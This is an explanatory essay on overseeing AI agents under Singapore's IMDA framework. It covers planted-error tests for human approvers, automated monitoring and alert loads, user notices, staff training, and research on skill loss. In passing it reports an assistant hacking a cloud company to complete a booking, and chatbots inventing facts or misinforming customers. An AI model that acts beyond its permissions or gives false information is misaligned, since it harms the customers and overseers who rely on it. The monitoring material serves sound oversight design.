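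Adding errors may also make people more attentive, because they tend to overlook rare things, and this is one reason airports do it. A deployer may therefore be measuring its approvers when they are more attentive than usual. Agent A's approver would normally see 20 wrong requests in 1,000, but during the test she would see 70 in 1,050. If the deployer stopped the tests, she might become less careful again.

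#### Doing the same with an agent

The software must cancel a test request even if the approver accepts it, or the importer could pay $18,000 to an invented supplier. It should also notify the approver promptly that the request was a test, before she calls the timber merchant about a supposed fraud.

That feedback could also mislead approvers. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who meet threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no test image. Likewise, a finance manager who stops a payment and learns that it was not a test might assume the payment is legitimate. The message should tell her to investigate the payment.

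The test should also measure wrongful rejections, because an approver who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. The deployer can count the genuine requests she turned down during the same period. The researchers at the airport could not do this because the system did not separate false alarms from bags that broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

For a small firm, the main limitation is having few requests. If the importer added errors at about the airport's rate of 3%, its finance manager would see fewer than four a month, and 100 tests would take more than two years. The importer could still learn something from one realistic attempt, such as emailing the agent a forged invoice with the payment blocked at the bank. This resembles the airport's covert tests and would check the agent, the approval screen and the manager together.

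A deployer should also track what happens after an approver catches an error. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how good the intervention was and whether the situation recovers, as well as detection, time and mental workload. If the finance manager rejects the forged invoice but the agent resubmits it the next week under another number, she has to catch the same fraud again.

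### Response times and unusual approvers

Response time is easy to misread because it doesn't show what the approver was doing. An expert may recognise in five seconds that a routine command is safe, and another approver may leave a request open for ten minutes while answering the phone. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. The researchers found no single behaviour that consistently separated good oversight from bad. Even a long exchange with an agent could consist of little more than "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had not worked.

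In their experiment with coding tasks, people spent longer on average when they found the hidden mistake. But finding a mistake can itself add time, because the person then has to fix it. People may also get faster without becoming more or less accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that showed what a task required and what the agent had assumed. The screen helped participants find errors faster and feel more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A manager who saw only the shorter times might wrongly conclude that the approvers were tired.

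Approval time is a more useful indicator for actions that need a check of a known minimum length. If the importer requires a phone call to the supplier about any changed account, it should question an approval given after four seconds. The finance manager may have called before she opened the request, in which case she can say so. For other requests, the deployer should compare approval times within one type of request, such as password resets, and compare each approver's times in the morning with their times late in the afternoon.

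Outlier analysis has a different weakness, because it assumes that the typical approver is judging well. Suppose four approvers each reject 1% of requests and a fifth rejects 6%. She may be rejecting correct actions out of excessive caution, she may be the only one who reads the requests, or she may have the hardest cases. A second review of her rejections would show whether they were right. If 50 of her 60 rejections were right, and the deployer had allocated the requests at random, the other four were probably approving requests they should have rejected. Outlier analysis would also fail to detect the problem if all five had stopped reading, because their rejection rates would be similar.

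Some people will also stand out by chance. Imagine 20 equally good approvers who each review 50 requests and have a 2% chance of rejecting any one of them. Each would be expected to reject one request, but there is about a 30% chance that at least one approver will reject four or more. The deployer should therefore treat an unusual pattern as a reason to review the decisions, not as a finding about the person. Sometimes the review will reveal a serious problem, such as an approver who lets a colleague use their login. The importer can't use this indicator because it has only one approver.

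### Whether the approver knows enough

None of the indicators directly measures whether an approver understands the subject. Someone who knows little about databases could take a long time over each command, reject a few that look strange and still have average figures. Job titles are not much better evidence, because a senior manager may have the authority to approve a database change without being able to tell that it will delete customer records.

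Placed errors can help show why an approver missed something, if the deployer follows them up. When an approver misses a command that would delete records, the deployer can show it to her again, with no time limit, and ask what is wrong with it. If she sees the problem immediately, she probably has the knowledge but was tired, rushed or too trusting. If she still can't see it, fewer requests or a longer break won't help, and the deployer should train her or send such commands to someone else.

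That may mean dividing approvals by subject. A clerk can judge whether an invoice matches an order, while an engineer should approve changes to the payment software. The ICO adds that reviewers need a manageable caseload and enough independence to influence senior decisions. Without that independence, an accounts clerk may recognise a bad payment and still approve it because the managing director wants the supplier paid today.

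### What measurement does to the people measured

IMDA recommends auditing approvers but does not discuss what an employer should do with an individual's results. In airport security, by comparison, the European Union requires extra training for screeners whose test scores fall below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise staff based on their scores.

The scores are not always precise enough for this. Buser and colleagues measured their reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance. If the test images were difficult enough, about 100 gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. For decisions that affect an individual, they recommend at least 0.8 and cite advice to aim above 0.9. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images in half a year, and reaching 0.9 took 481. In the final half-year, a reliability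 of 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than any screener had seen.

Few deployers could test an approver that often. If someone catches 45 of 50 placed errors, her true detection rate is plausibly anywhere from 79% to 96%, so it would be unfair to discipline her because a colleague caught 48. A low score is a reasonable basis for a conversation or training.

The indicators are more informative when nobody's bonus depends on them, because approvers will adapt to whatever their employer rewards. Suppose a manager sets a minimum override rate of 3%. Agent B's approver could meet it by rejecting 12 correct requests on top of the 18 errors she already catches, and 82 errors would still pass. She could meet a minimum response time by opening each request and waiting. If the manager also expects her to clear 200 requests a day, she may have no honest way to meet both targets.

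In their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' gaze, cursor movements and heartbeats. That is acceptable for volunteers in a study, but it would be very intrusive for an employer to monitor a clerk approving invoices this way. It might not help much either, because the researchers caution that the same physical response can reflect different mental processes.

Approvers should know that their employer places errors among the requests, even if they do not know which requests contain them. The screeners at the European airport knew they were being tested covertly, and the airport discussed the results with those involved. A similar discussion lets an approver explain that the request left out the changed account number or that it was her ninetieth that morning. If eight of ten approvers miss the same placed error, the deployer should redesign the request before retraining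 anybody.

### Automated monitoring and who reads the alerts

Even a perfect approver sees only the requests that reach her, so IMDA recommends automated monitoring alongside approvals. For example, anomaly detection might flag an agent that now reads 400 customer records a day instead of 40, even if nobody has set a limit.

IMDA suggests monitoring an agent's conversations with users, its use of tools and its model's reasoning separately, to help locate the source of a failure. It also recommends keeping logs that nobody can delete, so an approver who regretted approving a payment could not remove the record.

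The response should be proportionate to the risk, up to shutting the agent down. If the importer's agent began paying strangers, it would be shut down and the clerk would have to pay bills by hand. IMDA wants some human review at every level, so monitoring can reduce how much people have to read but can't replace their review.

Monitoring can add to staff's work. IMDA acknowledges that agents act at machine speed and produce large logs, which makes it hard to extract useful information in time. Suppose five of the 1,000 actions the online retailer's agent takes each day are harmful, and the monitoring software flags 90% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones. Staff would receive about 24 alerts a day, of which only four or five would involve harmful actions. At two minutes each, the alerts would take about 49 minutes to review, on top of the hour the retailer already spends on approvals.

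If the retailer made the software more sensitive, so that it flagged 98% of harmful actions but also 10% of harmless ones, it would raise about 104 alerts a day. Staff would need nearly three and a half hours to read them and would catch one more harmful action every two or three days, provided the extra alerts did not cause the fatigue that *Oversight Has a Capacity* describes.

How much people have to read also depends on how well a system selects what to show them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. That is a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks, which a deployer could not have predicted from the systems' accuracy.

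Deployers can test monitoring the same way they test approvers, by placing some harmful actions in a safe copy of the system and counting how many the monitoring flags. They should also record how many alerts turn out to be real. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, so it may be better to have software review some actions first. The retailer could let software block the most clearly harmful actions and send only the doubtful ones to staff. Someone could then recheck a few of the blocked actions each week in case the software is rejecting genuine refunds.

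## What deployers should tell and teach users

A customer who receives the wrong refund may notice the error before the retailer's monitoring software detects it, but she can help only if she knows that an AI agent handled her complaint and whom to tell. The framework's fourth dimension covers what people like her need to know.

IMDA divides end users into two groups. People who deal with an agent acting for an organisation, such as a shop's customers, should receive information. People who use agents in their own work, such as programmers with a coding assistant, should also receive training. The January version made the same division, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explained.

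A person's group depends on what they are doing with an agent. The furniture importer's accounts clerk is in the second group when she works with the bill-paying agent, and in the first when she asks a human resources agent how much leave she has left.

Some people fit neither group well. Alice, whose assistant hacked a cloud company to book her a class, had an agent acting on her behalf but no employer to train her. The cloud company did not choose to deal with the agent, and a job applicant may not know that an agent has ranked her application. IMDA's advice on information covers only users, but a deployer could easily publish its human contact where outsiders can find it too.

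### The information that users need

IMDA suggests telling people who deal with an agent about five things:

- **The agent itself.** The user interface should make clear at the start that the user is dealing with an agent. A sentence in separate documentation is not enough.
- **Its actions and decisions.** Users should know what the organisation has authorised the agent to do and decide.
- **Data.** The deployer should explain how the agent collects, stores and uses personal data, and obtain explicit consent first where necessary.
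- **The user's responsibilities.** These might include checking what the agent says. Users may also be able to set approval limits of their own.
- **A human contact.** Users should be able to reach the people responsible for the agent if it malfunctions or they are unhappy with a decision.

Suppose an invented airline, Tembusu Air, uses an agent to rebook passengers after it cancels a flight. The notice at the top of the chat could read:

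> **You are chatting with an AI agent, not a member of staff.** It can find your booking, offer you other flights and move you to the one you choose. It cannot charge you until you press "Confirm", and it cannot pay refunds or decide compensation claims. It uses your booking and this chat, which we keep for 90 days. It will read your medical or assistance requests only if you press "Allow". **Please check the names, date, airports and total price before you confirm.** If the agent gets our fare rules wrong, we will put it right. **To reach a person, press "Talk to staff" at any hour.** Staff can review and change anything the agent has decided.

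A passenger can read this notice in under a minute, and the airline can link to its full privacy policy for anyone who wants more detail. But the airline has to make each sentence true. If the agent "cannot pay refunds", the payment software should block refunds, because the agent might not follow an instruction in its prompt. The agent could also promise a refund it cannot pay, much as Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about a discount, so the airline should test what the agent says as well as what it does. The airline must also update the notice whenever it changes the agent's permissions.

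Consent is useful only where the passenger has a real choice. The agent cannot change a flight without opening the booking, so asking separate permission for that would add a click without protecting anyone. A medical request is more sensitive, and some passengers would rather discuss it with a person. They can refuse freely only if staff will still find them a flight, because nearly everyone will press "Allow" if the agent is the only way to get home that night.

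Access to a human contact is the most expensive promise for a deployer to keep. A telephone line that opens at nine in the morning does not help a passenger whose flight the airline cancelled at eleven the night before. The person who answers also needs the authority to change the result. If the agent has put two parents on one flight and their children on another, an employee who can only read the same screen and repeat the agent's answer cannot help them.

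IMDA describes the contacts as people responsible for the agent, but call-centre employees rarely are. So the airline needs a way for complaints to reach someone who can fix the agent. Without one, 50 families could report the same problem to 50 different employees, who would each fix one booking while the agent kept separating parents from children.

### Workday's notices and factsheets

Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, uses its own agents internally. Its Recruiter Agent helps screen and evaluate job candidates, and its Conversational Scheduling Agent arranges interviews, orientation and other events. Whenever an employee uses one of these agents, for example in Slack or Microsoft Teams, the interface shows a notice that the tool runs on AI and supports only certain actions.

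According to IMDA's case study, Workday's factsheets explain that an agent can compare candidates with a job's requirements, summarise their profiles, send reminders about interviews and collect feedback afterwards. They also state that an agent cannot decide whom to hire or promote, or initiate a change to an employee's records.

The list of things an agent cannot do is particularly useful. A recruiter who knows that the agent cannot reject anybody knows that the decision is still hers. But the list covers only formal powers, and an agent can influence a shortlist without them, as X0PA's rankings might. Workday describes what it tells the people who use its agents, but not what it tells applicants whom an agent has screened. Applicants have the most to lose from a mistake, and may need the human contact more than recruiters do.

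In sensitive work such as screening, the agents explain each recommendation by listing the data they considered, the main factors and any uncertainties or risks. However, in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) shares Green's concern that explanations may increase trust without improving judgement. The parts a recruiter can check are therefore the most valuable. For example, a recruiter can learn what to ask at the interview from "This score does not reflect the candidate's two years abroad, because her CV gives no job title for them", but not from "Strong overall match".

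### Whether users should double-check everything

As an example of a user's responsibilities, IMDA suggests asking the user to "double-check all information provided by the agent". This makes some sense, because agents do invent facts and a deployer that didn't tell its customers so would be misleading them. An employee who asks the human resources agent about parental leave can also check the answer in the company's policy.

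Tembusu Air's passenger is in a weaker position. She can check the spelling of her name, her travel dates and the total price before she pays. But if the agent tells her that her ticket does not qualify for a free change, checking that would require her to find the fare conditions, work out which ones apply to her ticket and learn why the flight was cancelled, which only the airline can be sure of.

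Having customers check the agent's answers is also very inefficient. Suppose the agent rebooks 2,000 passengers on a stormy day and gives 1% of them wrong information about the fare rules. If every passenger spent ten minutes checking, that would take 333 hours in total, or nearly 17 hours for each of the 20 mistakes, and many of those given wrong information would still not notice. The airline could instead use ordinary software to check the agent's answers against its fare table before passengers see them.

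Most passengers would not check at all. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI system when its output is harder to verify independently. The research concerns clinicians, but if customers behave similarly, asking them to check everything will have the least effect on the answers that most need checking.

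The request can also move the burden from the deployer to the customer. For example, an airline's agent might wrongly tell a passenger that her new ticket includes a suitcase, and she then has to pay $80 for it at the airport. If the notice told her to double-check everything, the employee at the desk can say she should have read the baggage rules. Consumer law may limit how far the airline can rely on that reply, but many people would pay and give up.

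This conflicts with another IMDA recommendation, in its advice on dividing responsibility, that deployers give users enough information to hold the organisation accountable. A passenger can hardly hold the airline accountable for a wrong answer if the airline has already told her that relying on the answer was her own mistake. IMDA does not say what should happen when a user fails to check, but the framework's central rule, that the deployer remains accountable, implies that the airline should still correct the error.

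A deployer can satisfy both recommendations by asking users to check specific things. In its notice, Tembusu Air asks the passenger to check four things that she knows or can see on the screen, and accepts responsibility for the fare rules. If the agent has to explain a rule, it should link to the rule so that a passenger who doubts the answer can read it.

IMDA does not specify what else a user needs to hold the organisation accountable. A passenger disputing a fare would need at least a copy of the conversation, the rule the agent applied, and a reference number that staff can use to find the log entry. She should also know when to expect a reply. The airline will already have most of this information if it keeps the logs IMDA recommends, so giving it to her should take little extra work.

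### What to teach people who work with agents

An employee who uses an agent at work can do more damage with it than a customer can, and may also be the person who approves its actions. IMDA therefore recommends training on how agents work and how to oversee them. The furniture importer could cover the main subjects like this:

| Subject | What the accounts clerk might learn |
|---|---|
| Suitable uses | Use the agent to match invoices with orders. Do not give it confidential papers, such as a supplier's legal claim |
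| Giving instructions | Write "pay invoice 417 to the account on file, and ask me if the account differs", not "pay the timber bill" |
| The agent's range of actions | It can change suppliers' bank details as well as send money |
| Common failures | It may invent an order number, or get stuck repeating a step after an error |
| Reporting errors | When you reject a payment, record what was wrong so that somebody can correct the cause |
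| Refreshers | Every few months, go through new features and the mistakes that colleagues have found |

The training in the third row could have made the biggest difference in the $18,000 fraud, because it would have given the clerk a reason to look for changed bank details. This training takes little work, since it mainly involves telling people what the deployer already knows about its own system.

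Better instructions help, but they cannot replace a limit in the payment software. The clerk also needs to know how to recognize an endless loop. For example, the agent might send the same payment file to the bank six times because it never received a confirmation. She should know how to pause the agent before looking for the cause.

Reporting errors takes effort, and the person who reports one may never see any benefit. If the clerk corrects the same misread invoice every week without telling anybody, the agent will keep misreading it. The importer could add a short "what was wrong?" box to the rejection screen and have the finance manager read the entries every Friday. When a report leads to a fix, she should tell the clerk, so that the clerk has a reason to report the next error.

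#### Ant International's readable workflows

Ant International is trialling a method called High-Order Program, or HOP, in which staff describe an agent's task in plain language and confirm the procedure before it becomes code. The software lists the agent's steps and the limits on what it may do in a document called a HopSpec, which subject experts, compliance officers and product managers can read and edit.

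IMDA's case study gives an example from cybersecurity. In a reverse shell attack, malicious code on a victim's computer connects out to the attacker, which avoids defences designed to detect break-ins. The connection can look like ordinary traffic and the code can take many forms, so a security analyst may have no standard procedure for finding it. The analyst can start by asking the software whether any outgoing connections look suspicious. The software proposes a procedure that examines file names, file locations and the addresses the files connect to. It can suggest several approaches with a confidence score for each, and the analyst revises the procedure until it is good enough to confirm.

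A written procedure lets people find a mistake before the agent acts. A compliance officer who cannot read code can still notice that step four sends customer data to the wrong department. The procedure may also teach new employees how the work is done, and they could follow it by hand if the agent stopped working, though the case study does not claim either benefit.

The person reviewing the procedure still has to know the subject. An experienced analyst might see that an attacker could give the malicious file an innocent name and add a step to deal with that, while a new recruit might find the proposed procedure convincing and confirm it. Ant International has not published how often its staff correct a procedure, or how often the code differs from the text they confirmed.

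### Whether training improves oversight

IMDA cites no evidence that training makes people better at overseeing agents, and the research from medicine is not very encouraging. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of how far doctors follow mistaken advice from ChatGPT. Sánchez reports that all 44 participating doctors had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult the model when they wished. The group that received suggestions with deliberate, serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the group that received the model's ordinary suggestions.

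The doctors had twenty hours of training, far more than most employers would give a clerk, and were still susceptible to bad advice. But the trial had no untrained group, so it could not show how much the training helped. Untrained doctors might have done much worse, which would make the course worthwhile.

Other research is more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from a language model when they also receive AI-literacy training. That evidence concerns getting good results from a model, which is a different skill from noticing its mistakes. Practice with feedback may do more to help users notice mistakes, as it seemed to do for the programmers Dissanayake and colleagues tested.

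On this evidence, a deployer should probably spend less training time on general talks about hallucination and more on practice with realistic errors. The importer's clerk could check 20 old invoices, four of them altered, and learn straight away which ones she missed. This would take perhaps an hour, and the finance manager could repeat the exercise with different invoices at the next refresher.

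A larger employer could test whether its course works by training approvers at different times. Suppose it has 20 approvers, picks ten at random to take the course in March, and trains the rest in April, so that everyone still gets the training. Between the two courses, it places 20 known errors among the requests each person reviews. If the trained group catches 140 of its 200 errors and the other group catches 110, the course has probably helped, unless one or two unusually good approvers account for the difference.

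Knowing the work seems to protect people from accepting wrong suggestions better than knowing about AI does, though far from completely. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for very experienced ones. When it was correct, both groups were right about 80% of the time. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a much higher rate than in real use, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital. But the experiment suggests that the best approvers are people who have done the job for years, and agents may leave fewer people with that experience.

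### The concern about tradecraft

Tradecraft is IMDA's word for the basic working skills that people may lose as agents take over tasks. New staff often learn these skills through entry-level work. An importer's accounts clerk who spends her first year matching invoices with orders learns which suppliers send confusing bills and what a normal timber price looks like. If an agent does the matching from her first day, she may never learn this, and in five years the importer could ask her to approve an agent's work without her ever having done that work herself.

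The loss can also stop a business from operating. IMDA warns that staff may no longer know how to carry out a critical process by hand when agents malfunction or become unavailable. Suppose the importer's agent is down for two days, with 30 bills due. A clerk who knows the work might need ten minutes per bill and finish in five hours. If she has to find out where the orders are, how the bank's website works and who can authorise each payment, she might need 40 minutes per bill. That would take 20 hours, and she has only 16 working hours before the bills are late.

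IMDA asks organisations to identify the core capabilities of each job and give staff enough training and work experience to keep them. This advice is reasonable if skill loss is a real danger. The framework's footnote cites *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) as an example of a study of skill loss, but the paper's findings are mostly evidence against it.

#### What *Generative AI at Work* found

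The researchers studied 5,172 customer support employees at a large company that sells business software. The company gradually gave them a tool, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested replies during text conversations with customers. The employees could use, edit or ignore each suggestion. With the tool, they resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and less skilled employees resolved 30% more. After two months with the tool, new staff performed as well as colleagues who had more than six months' experience but no tool.

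In the November 2024 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether employees were learning from the tool or merely copying its replies by looking at how fast they worked when the system broke down and the replies stopped. Employees still finished conversations 15% to 25% faster than before they had the tool. Those who had used it for three months gained more than those who had used it for only a month, who gained little, as one would expect if they were learning. Only employees who had followed the suggestions closely from the start were faster during a breakdown.

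The results for breakdowns are less certain than the main results. Breakdowns were rare, and customers may have had different problems during them. The estimated gain was also at least as large without the tool as with it, and it would be odd if taking away help made people faster. The researchers could measure only how long these conversations lasted, not whether they solved the customer's problem.

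The paper does contain some warnings about skill. The best employees came to follow the suggestions more often, even though the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if the best employees contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the system will have less to learn from. They also mention research in which people who followed satellite navigation learned less about an area than people who used a map. None of this shows that the support staff lost skills.

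The bigger problem with the footnote is that the tool was not an agent in IMDA's sense. It showed employees good replies, which they sent themselves, and they saw how customers responded. Even when it was working, it made no suggestion in 30% to 40% of conversations, so staff regularly practised without it. An agent that settles complaints alone would give a new employee nothing to read and no customers to talk to. The study is good evidence that AI can teach people who stay involved in the work, but it doesn't show what happens to people whose tasks an agent takes over.

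*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence (2025)* describes an experiment that comes closer to that situation. Researchers randomly assigned 3,144 customers to 40 salespeople, who worked with or without a chatbot that handled the early part of the sale. The chatbot filtered out uninterested people and left the harder cases to the staff. Skilled salespeople benefited most, while less skilled ones took longer to finish their work. The experiment did not test whether anyone lost skills, but beginners usually learn on easy customers, and the chatbot had removed many of those.

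### Newer studies of skill loss

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. The researchers varied the cost of asking, and people asked more often when the cost was low. Those who asked for help did worse once the AI was gone, while those who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. Because people chose whether to ask, some of the difference may reflect who chose to ask, although the researchers used a statistical model to separate initial ability from learning.

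Wu and colleagues also found that people's performance with the AI overpredicted how well they would do alone. This matters for any employer that relies on performance reviews. A finance manager who sees a new clerk process 120 bills a month with the agent and make no mistakes may badly overestimate what the clerk could do alone.

The best evidence from real work comes from colonoscopies. Doctors look for polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, a type of polyp, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in colonoscopies they did without AI.

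*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

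| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their detection rate still seemed higher afterwards than at the start, but the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few of the colonoscopies in the last phase. Once the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy, the gain almost disappeared. The results therefore don't clearly show that the group learned from the AI or lost skill. Detection fell for six of the 13 doctors, rose for five and stayed about the same for two.

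Neither study is conclusive. The Polish researchers compared two short periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the second period may have included patients with fewer adenomas. In Norway, three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to reveal a modest change. Doctors in training also improve with time, which could hide some loss of skill.

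The timing of the measurements may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after the AI is gone. That would reassure a hospital that gave up its AI system, but it would be less helpful to a company whose agent suddenly failed. Like the Polish doctors, its staff would be used to having help, and they would not have months to readjust.

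Learning with AI from the start may not be harmful either. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally, and reported that the AI-trained group had better quality measures in later colonoscopies. The study covered only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the result.

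In all the colonoscopy studies, the doctor still held the instrument and examined the bowel while the AI pointed things out. An agent that performs a whole task leaves its user much less practice, so it could plausibly harm skills more than these systems did. There is little direct evidence either way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* explains that the data sets with millions of observations of AI use do not record what users learned, while the experiments that measure learning rarely have more than about a thousand participants.

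### How a deployer can keep the skills it needs

Deployers have good reason to take precautions before the evidence is certain, because the precautions take little effort and lost experience takes years to replace. Still, no organisation can preserve every skill that an agent makes unnecessary, and trying would waste most of the agent's benefit. IMDA limits its advice to core capabilities but does not explain how to identify them. A deployer could start with the skills needed for work that must continue during a breakdown, then add whatever an approver has to know to recognise a bad request. The importer, for example, has to be able to pay its bills and spot a forged invoice, but it probably does not need anyone who can format the monthly payments report by hand.

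Regular practice is the simplest way to keep a skill. The clerk could process ten randomly chosen bills from the month's 120 herself, without seeing the agent's answers. At ten minutes each, this would take 100 minutes and cost about $50 at $30 an hour. She could then compare her results with the agent's, which would also show the finance manager some of the agent's mistakes. In the puzzle experiment, the people who made more effort on their own improved more, which supports having the clerk do the bills before she sees the agent's answers.

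A new employee should process a much larger share of the bills by hand at first, perhaps all of them in her first month, half in the second and a quarter in the third. The importer would get less out of its agent during that time, and an impatient manager will be tempted to skip this training. A manager who skips it should at least not make her an approver until she has done the work somewhere else.

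The importer should also test what its staff can do without the agent. Sánchez proposes evaluating audits of doctors' unassisted competence as a safety measure, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that such audits work. An ordinary business could switch the agent off for a day each quarter, after warning staff but not suppliers, and see which bills go unpaid. If the test falls on a quiet day, staff can discover problems, such as a missing password for the bank's website, before the end of the financial year.
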